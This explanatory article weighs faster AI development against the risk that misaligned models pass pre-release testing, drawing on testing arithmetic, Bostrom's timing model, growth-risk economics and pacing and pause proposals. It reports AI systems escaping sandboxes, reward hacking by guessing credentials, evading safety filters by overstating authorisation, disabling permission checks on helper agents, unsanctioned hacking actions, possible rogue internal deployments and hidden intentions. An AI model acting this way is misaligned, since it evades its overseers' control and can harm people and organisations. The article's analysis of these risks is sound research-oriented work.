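# The Speed of AI Development and the Misaligned Systems That Pass Testing: Weighing Economic Gain Against Risk

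## What is being traded against what

The tradeoff between speed and safety in artificial intelligence concerns how fast developers should build and release more capable systems. Faster work brings economic, scientific and medical gains sooner, but it can also leave less time to examine each system, so more systems with harmful goals or behaviors go into use before anyone notices. Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because they could bring the largest gains and do the most damage.

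Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, shows both sides of the trade. Its *System Card* (2026), the document Anthropic published alongside the release, reports that teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, using an early version of the model. Seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without it. During testing of the same model, an outside partner caught it exploiting a security hole to read files beyond its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

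### What misalignment is

An AI system is misaligned if it has aims or settled habits that its developers did not intend and would reject. The term covers many behaviours besides plotting against developers. When Anthropic's staff assessed Mythos 5.1, they looked for lying, attempts to escape the sandbox, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. When announcing an earlier model, Anthropic also counted cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour.

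Developers can produce such habits by accident. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as science problems and programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what the developer intended. While Mythos 5.1 was in training, some exercises in operating a computer inadvertently rewarded guessing login credentials, and the habit carried over to other exercises. Anthropic audited the exercises and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

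Guessing passwords is at least easy to recognise once somebody looks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment known to the company from misalignment that is not, and pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. Context-dependent misalignment is harder for testers to find because they have to create the right circumstances, through foresight or luck.

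### One model from training to release

Pre-release testing means the checks that a developer or an outside evaluator makes before anyone uses a model, inside or outside the company. In practice, training, testing and trial use overlap. Mythos 5.1's knowledge of the world runs to June 2026, at most three months before its release, which left little time to finish each stage before starting the next. Anthropic's staff tested snapshots, which are copies of the model taken at successive points in training, while training continued.

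Anthropic monitored its employees' use of the model before customers had access and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

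Internal use carries its own risks. In early 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that agents working inside these companies could have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, is quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He argues that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the barrier that matters.

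Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1. They generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, read hundreds by hand, and used tools that examine a model's internal workings. Overall, the model behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, and better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The staff acknowledged that their automated audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of interactions among several AI agents.

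Outside evaluators found something the company's own tests had not. After the partner caught the new model reading files outside its sandbox, it investigated further and discovered that Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, had used the same exploit. But outside testing depends on companies granting access voluntarily, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. METR's (2026) observations on the next model, Mythos 5.2, concern an early snapshot and are dated 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model came out on 9 November.

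Testing after release sometimes changes a model's risk assessment. Mythos 5 came out in June. On 4 August the UK institute reported that the model had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By September Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In the Mythos 5.1 card, its staff conceded that outside evaluators, not the company's internal evaluations, had caught the recent cases. These cases show that internal testing sometimes fails, but not how often.

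### Counting what gets through

A little arithmetic makes the trade easier to argue about. Suppose that developers test N systems a year and that a share q of them are misaligned. The miss rate, m, is the share of misaligned systems entering testing that pass it. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound systems that testing wrongly holds back. An undetected misaligned system is one that has passed testing and is in use. The expected number of new ones each year is

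N × q × m

and their share of all released systems is

qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

The numerator counts the misaligned systems that pass, and the denominator counts all systems that pass, whether misaligned or sound. The values N = 20, q = 0.1, m = 0.2 and f = 0.1 are illustrative, not estimates. With these values, a year's 20 systems divide as follows.

| | Released | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
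| Misaligned | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Sound | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| All systems | 16.6 | 3.4 | 20 |

So an average of 0.4 undetected misaligned systems enter use each year, or two every five years, which is about 2.4 percent of releases. If the systems are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 33 percent. Independence is doubtful, though, because models from one company share training methods and tests, and Fable 5 and its successor shared an exploit. Shared faults don't change the average, but they cluster the failures, so more years have none and more years have several.

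Doubling N to 40 doubles the number of misaligned systems released each year to 0.8 and leaves their share of releases at 2.4 percent. A company could truthfully report that its releases are as safe as before while the number of misaligned systems in the world grows twice as fast. If the rush also doubled the miss rate to 0.4, the number released would rise to 1.6 a year, four times the baseline.

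The drawback of caution is that false alarms delay sound systems. Suppose developers tighten their tests, so that the miss rate halves to 0.1 and the false alarm rate doubles to 0.2. They now let through 0.2 misaligned systems a year instead of 0.4, but they hold back 3.6 sound systems instead of 1.8. For each additional misaligned system they stop, they delay nine more sound ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a delayed sound system would have contributed and what an undetected misaligned one would have done, and these figures don't measure either.

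It also simplifies by treating every model as either sound or misaligned. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 knowing about several unwanted habits, so the share q has to count only misalignment bad enough that a developer who knew of it would hold the model back. Nobody can calculate m from a record of past tests, because a miss doesn't show up in the record until something goes wrong.

### Volume, speed and the hazard rate

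The "volume" of misaligned AI may refer to the number of distinct models, running copies, or harmful acts. N × q × m counts distinct models. One model can run as a great many copies at once, all with the same faults, so there can be an enormous number of misaligned copies even if there is only one misaligned model. Harmful acts need a separate count because a copy may behave well nearly all the time. A fault that appears in 0.01 percent of outputs would appear 100,000 times in a billion outputs. Most of those instances might be trivial, but a single act by a single copy could also matter more than all the rest.

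"Speed" is just as ambiguous. It can mean how quickly the best models improve or how often new models are released, which directly affects N. It can also mean how quickly firms and public bodies put existing models to use. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy it without building it. These three speeds can change independently. A company may improve its models rapidly in private but release few of them, and hospitals could widely adopt last year's model while frontier research stood still.

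Risk analysts calculate how danger accumulates over time using a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 a month. The chance of getting through one month without a catastrophe is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.89, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. If nobody lowers the rate, the chance over five years is about 45 percent, so a monthly risk that looks tolerable can become alarming.

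### The pace in 2026 and the three positions

Capability growth appears to have quickened this year. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. It only partly measures what the models can do, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code and, as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

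Releases are frequent too. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, is dated 22 September. At that rate, one company would supply about half of the 20 systems a year in the illustration.

Anthropic also has newer models than the ones it has released. Charts it published on 4 December include three, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Outsiders can see little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative in assessing how far AI was speeding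 up the company's own research.

There are three competing positions on what to do. Some people want to move quickly because they believe that delay also harms people and that developers learn to fix systems by using them. Others favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits and that each promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. A third group wants to pause first, temporarily halting improvements to frontier capabilities. The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked all AI companies to stop training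 systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.

People who accept all of the arithmetic can still disagree about whether haste raises the miss rate, or whether wide use exposes faults that no test would have found. They also disagree about how harm grows with the number of undetected systems, since ten might do ten times the damage of one, far more, or hardly any more. They value the economic and medical gains differently, and differ on how much risk of catastrophe those gains could justify. Slowing down makes sense only if the extra months produce safer systems, which is disputed. And a company or country that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival.

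## The case for moving quickly

Supporters of rapid AI development often accept that it could end in catastrophe. But they argue that the world without advanced AI is dangerous too, so people will die because of delay, which may not even improve safety. Some count the people who would die while waiting. Others argue that growth makes civilisation safer in the long run, or that developers learn things from releasing a system that they can't learn in a laboratory.

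### Delay has victims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers of advanced AI a serious subject, so his latest paper surprised many of his readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when AI far beyond human ability should arrive to best serve the people alive today. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of a heart condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

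He counts only the interests of existing people, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and he measures those interests mainly by the length and quality of their lives. Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure p, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

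(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever p is below about 97 percent. That figure owes almost everything to the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Now or never is an artificial choice, since developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. But each year of waiting costs the lives of about one person in 40. Let d₀ be that death rate, d₁ the much lower death rate after a successful launch, and s the rate at which safety research shrinks the chance of failure. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of failure exceeds

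(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + s).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 percent. A system that starts with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone gets there in eight months, and the model then recommends launching it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many other combinations, including these:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
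|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves slowly, an early launch is usually better because waiting reduces the risk very little. When safety improves quickly, a fairly early launch is better because a short wait achieves most of the reduction that any wait could. A long delay makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

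Bostrom then adds complications, which change the best delay but in most cases don't make it very long. In the earlier example, with a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent annual progress, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also care less about an extra year the more years they already have, the best delay is 1.1 years, and the chance of failure at launch is still 17.9 percent.

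#### The late pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. He therefore distinguishes between the period before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks, and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his illustrations, research reduces risk at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 or 10 percent for five more years, and at 2 percent after that.

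With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause in Bostrom's eight scenarios ranges from nothing to 1.3 years. If developers can also choose how soon to reach AGI, they should often hurry. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety research until then removes only 5 percent of the risk each year. The best plan would be to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

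The lengths of these pauses come almost directly from his assumptions. Many last exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years, the points where he assumes progress slows. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research would advance with a finished AGI to study, so the model supports pausing while the research is productive but can't show how long that will be.

It may be better to let test results determine the launch date than to fix it in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, letting developers test the system during the pause and act on the results lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are better off in both, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and must wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom warns that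 the benefit depends on whether decision-makers let the results change their plans.

He also argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and many of them can't wait for better odds. A government that prioritized the worst off would therefore move faster. He worries about badly designed pauses too. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If computing power and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. For such reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

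#### What extinction would end

A delay postpones the benefits of superintelligence, but extinction would permanently eliminate them, along with everything else later generations might have had. Bostrom's model does not account for this difference. He notes that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. The model therefore treats a 20 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certainty that 20 percent of people die, although only the first risks extinction.

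In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, and adds that living people care about more than their own well-being. He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a substantial risk of an AI apocalypse. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

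Bostrom has answered similar criticisms in an online discussion of the paper. He claims only that the person-affecting view may be one component of a more plausible view, not that it is correct. He also notes that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. A critic in the same discussion replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, since a politician who neglects nuclear waste would still be horrified to learn that no more children would be born.

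The case for haste in Bostrom's paper comes mainly from the decision to count only people now alive. If the aim is instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival, the background danger in his formula becomes the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, which is much smaller than one in 40. If that chance is 0.1 percent, and a successful launch removes it, the threshold for launching drops from about 19 percent to about 0.9 percent. For a system with a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent annual progress, the best delay rises from eight months to 29 years, though progress might not continue for that long. Bostrom acknowledges that his own 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

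### Growth can lower risk in the long run

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that even someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation should usually welcome faster technological progress. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee known for his forecasts of superintelligence. The paper covers technology in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well as AI.

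Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the difference between state risk and step risk, which they call transition risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists or is in use. A nuclear arsenal creates state risk because each year brings another chance of war. Step risk comes with each advance to a more powerful technology, however long the advance takes. An experiment that might go disastrously wrong creates step risk.

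#### Passing quickly through danger

Faster progress reduces state risk, which builds up for as long as civilisation remains at a dangerous level of technology. If the hazard rate during such a period is 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 18 percent if the period lasts 20 years and about 10 percent if it lasts ten. To calculate the total risk across all levels of technology, divide the hazard rate at each level by the speed of progress there, then add the results. Greater speed makes every term in that sum smaller.

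Moving quickly does little good unless technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Stopping permanently doesn't help, because the hazard rate then stays where it is. The only hope for a very long future is that the present danger is temporary, and in that case faster progress gets us to safety sooner.

Technology seems to have made the world more dangerous so far, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger should be temporary because safety is a luxury. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate. In a poor society extra consumption is precious, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable, so the planner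 spends more on safety and the hazard rate eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and many have described pollution in the same way.

Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough, which requires the benefit of extra consumption to shrink quickly. In the model, this means that a parameter, γ, must be greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that it is, and use 1.5 in their main example. In that example, the hazard rate is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has a 65 percent chance of surviving all future dangers of its own making. A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Over a long future that would be a large benefit, but a rush that added even a 2 percent chance of catastrophe would more than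 cancel it.

#### When haste adds danger

Step risk, by contrast, does not depend on speed. If laboratories run 20 experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent, whether they take 20 years or ten. Cancelling dangerous experiments would lower the total risk, but running them all more slowly would not.

That is true only if an experiment is equally dangerous however many others are going on at the same time. Faster growth does add step risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which means that each increase in the number of experiments a year raises the hazard by more than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The total risk over a given stretch of technology is then proportional to

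speed^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total hazard. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes the hazard rate four times as high for half as long, so the total hazard doubles. In the 20-experiment example, the chance of catastrophe would rise from about 18 percent to about 33 percent.

The earlier arithmetic about testing works the same way. Whether haste adds step risk depends heavily on how it affects testing. If rushing doubles the miss rate, developers let through twice as many misaligned systems out of any given number they test, but if the miss rate stays the same, they let through the same number, only sooner.

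Good policy can make speed less dangerous, because a faster pace also prompts the planner to take more precautions. In the 2024 model, once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration adds step risk only if ζ is greater than

1 + β / (γ − 1),

where β measures how strongly those sacrifices reduce the hazard. If β and γ are both 2, for example, the threshold is 3 instead of 1. But this assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every laboratory in the area, and contrast it with safety equipment, which each laboratory has to have for itself. Pre-release testing is more like the equipment. Evaluators can reuse their methods, but they still have to examine each new model.

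#### How the claim has changed

Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled a society that could choose the direction of its innovation, and suggested that we may live in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the odds of survival in the long run.

According to a published *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that this model made consumption the source of existential risk, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2024 paper makes the hazard rate depend on technology, also considers step risk, and calls the supposed tradeoff between growth and survival "typically illusory".

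In the latest and more careful version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth can raise consumption and reduce risk. Convex step risk can limit the safest rate, although the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Beyond the limit, going faster is more dangerous, and nobody knows whether AI development is already past it.

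Critics of slowing down have welcomed the theory, sometimes without its qualifications. Web Smith writes in the 2PM article for business readers that risk is "outrun", not eliminated by waiting. The commentator James Pethokoukis uses the 2024 paper in *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, to argue that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", though he notes that the economist Chad Jones reaches a more cautious conclusion. The economist Tyler Cowen commented on a draft of the 2024 paper, and a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), introduced its successor with the one-word comment "Self-recommending".

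The model provides less support for opposing regulation, because growth makes its imaginary world safer largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that nothing in their paper supports the view that society should never give up much consumption for safety, which they think some readers might take from the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto."

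#### A short, fast transition

Superintelligence might arrive within a few years, which could be too soon for this process to work. In the main example, technology grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard rate takes more than a century to rise and fall. The example also assumes a planner who responds immediately and in the best possible way. Real governments take years to agree on rules, and a company that profits from a risky system doesn't bear most of the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people may fail to coordinate on safety spending even when they see the risk growing. It adds that a powerful AI whose values became fixed too early might go on underestimating the danger.

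Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves show how acceleration could be fatal. In their example, safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, as they might if regulators need years to learn. The hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive, but if acceleration makes technology grow faster than 1 + t, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

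The paper's reassuring result for state risk holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, including protective technology. Companies racing to build more capable models meet this condition only if their safety research keeps pace. The paper notes that speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering diseases may do more good than speeding up both, and the same reasoning would favour safety research over capability research.

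A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument probably fails if AI makes the peak of the risk curve high enough. However high the peak is, civilisation should still cross it quickly if it has to cross and can't lower it. But if people can lower the peak by preparing for it, some extra years at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year may be well worth the added risk. Ten such years would carry a total risk of about 1 percent, so they would be worth it if they cut the danger from AI from, say, 10 percent to 8.

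### Release teaches what laboratories cannot

Developers also defend early release as a way to make AI safer. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems in stages, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next release. This gives the public and the government experience with AI while it is still relatively weak. Bostrom similarly fears that a pause could leave the world facing much stronger systems without having practiced with weaker ones.

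Releasing a model widely can reveal faults that testing misses. A fault that appears in 0.01 percent of outputs has only about a 10 percent chance of showing up in a test of 1,000 outputs, but it will appear repeatedly in wide use. Customers also put models into situations that no tester thought of, which can expose misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A laboratory can run more tests, but it has trouble imitating the variety of uses that millions of people will find.

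Pethokoukis takes a similar view of society as a whole. He writes that rich countries can "solve problems as they happen" and don't need perfect foresight, which is impossible anyway. He quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who have to know in advance how everything will turn out can't do anything.

The Mythos 5 case, in which Anthropic tightened its precautions after the UK institute's report, gives some support to learning from release. But specialists made the discovery through a test, not ordinary customers. The institute might have made it before the release with enough access and time, so the case supports longer outside testing at least as strongly.

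Learning from release also requires the next system to resemble the last one. If capabilities grow quickly between releases, the lessons may be out of date by the time developers apply them. The argument therefore favours small steps and prompt release of existing systems rather than improving the best models as fast as possible. A company that improves its models quickly in private and releases a much stronger one a year later gives the public little chance to adapt. Someone who believes in learning from release could want frontier capabilities to grow more slowly without contradiction.

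Above all, people can learn from a mistake only if they notice it and survive it. When a model tends to guess passwords, its developer can change the training and replace the model. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably hide its intentions and perhaps its intelligence too. Months of good behaviour in public would then be poor evidence of safety, and the first clear failure could come when nobody could switch the system off. Even without deception, faults take time to find. The institute's report came about two months after the release of Mythos 5, which was soon enough for the faults it found but would be far too late for a fault that could cause a catastrophe in a day.

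## The case for slowing down, and the case for stopping first

News reports tend to call any proposal for AI companies to ease off a "slowdown", but the word covers two incompatible plans. Pacing only slows the improvement of the best models, while a pause halts it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the best-known advocate of pacing, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Advocates of a pause reply that his plan would provide far less time than is needed.

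### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He argues this even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this is the main reason progress has sped up so sharply since the summer. Left unchecked, it could move too fast for anyone to understand and control the results. His other reason is the July incident in which OpenAI agents, during a hacking test, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to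 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

That forecast is a worry rather than a calculated estimate, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the exact date. The incident showed that agents can be badly misaligned while still too weak to do much harm. If capabilities grow faster than developers can correct the misalignment, the next such incident will involve stronger agents with the same faults.

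Amodei sees little value in the pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, because nobody could say what developers would do with it. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well.

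Bostrom's argument for a late pause rests on the same idea, that safety research goes faster once there are models worth studying. But research on models is only one use of time. Governments could have spent the years since 2023 learning to track chips and verify agreements, which doesn't require a deceptive model to study. The 2023 letter may still have been wrong to ask for a six-month pause, because six months would not have been long enough for that work.

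In late November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* against the view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He therefore wants to slow down but not stop. He opposes stopping because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe AI is possible, he writes, it would stop building.

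Anthropic's strategy depends on this optimism. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and its rivals copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

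The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks small. Mowshowitz also thinks the strategy sets off two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate. The criticism is limited but fair. When a good practice spreads from one company to another, it shows that rivals can be shamed or tempted into caution, but not that the practice is good enough.

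### A letter asking for brakes

In late July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. Fortune (2026) noted that these companies normally compete fiercely.

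The signers believe that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to control them. They want industry and governments to have the option of slowing development to gain time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

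The letter's signers want mechanisms for slowing AI development but leave open when to use them, which helps explain why so many people could sign. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI, but the letter does not call for a slowdown yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that companies should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

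OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in cautious terms. Its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, but the Hugging Face break-in shook him. He told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. After Amodei's September essay, he agreed outright that "we need to pace the frontier", in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He also promised, as Amodei had, to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown,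 Altman and Musk agree*.

Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* to reserving superintelligence for a handful of organisations, as Semafor reported. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in July that his officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

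The support of rival chief executives is evidence that people inside the industry share the worry, but none of these statements commits a company to a particular speed. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was the more careful of the two. He quit the industry a few days before Amodei's September essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

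### Stopping before an agreement

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, co-written by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, described an AI race that ends badly. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding that ending. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

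Axios' *First look* summarises the deal as a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance slowly and reveal everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Thomas Larsen, another author, wants the most dangerous part of the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the time is for solving alignment, sharing the benefits, and keeping extraordinary power out of a few hands. The last two don't depend on how quickly researchers can make a model safe, and either might take longer.

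Eli Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible rather than wait for a treaty. The pause would buy time and show China that the Americans are serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement. American companies would resume only if the negotiators failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. The companies would then move as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China too.

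The pause could therefore end, depending on how China responds. The authors think even getting that far is unlikely. Timewell reports that they give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and a full-speed race 25 to 50 percent. A Semafor columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

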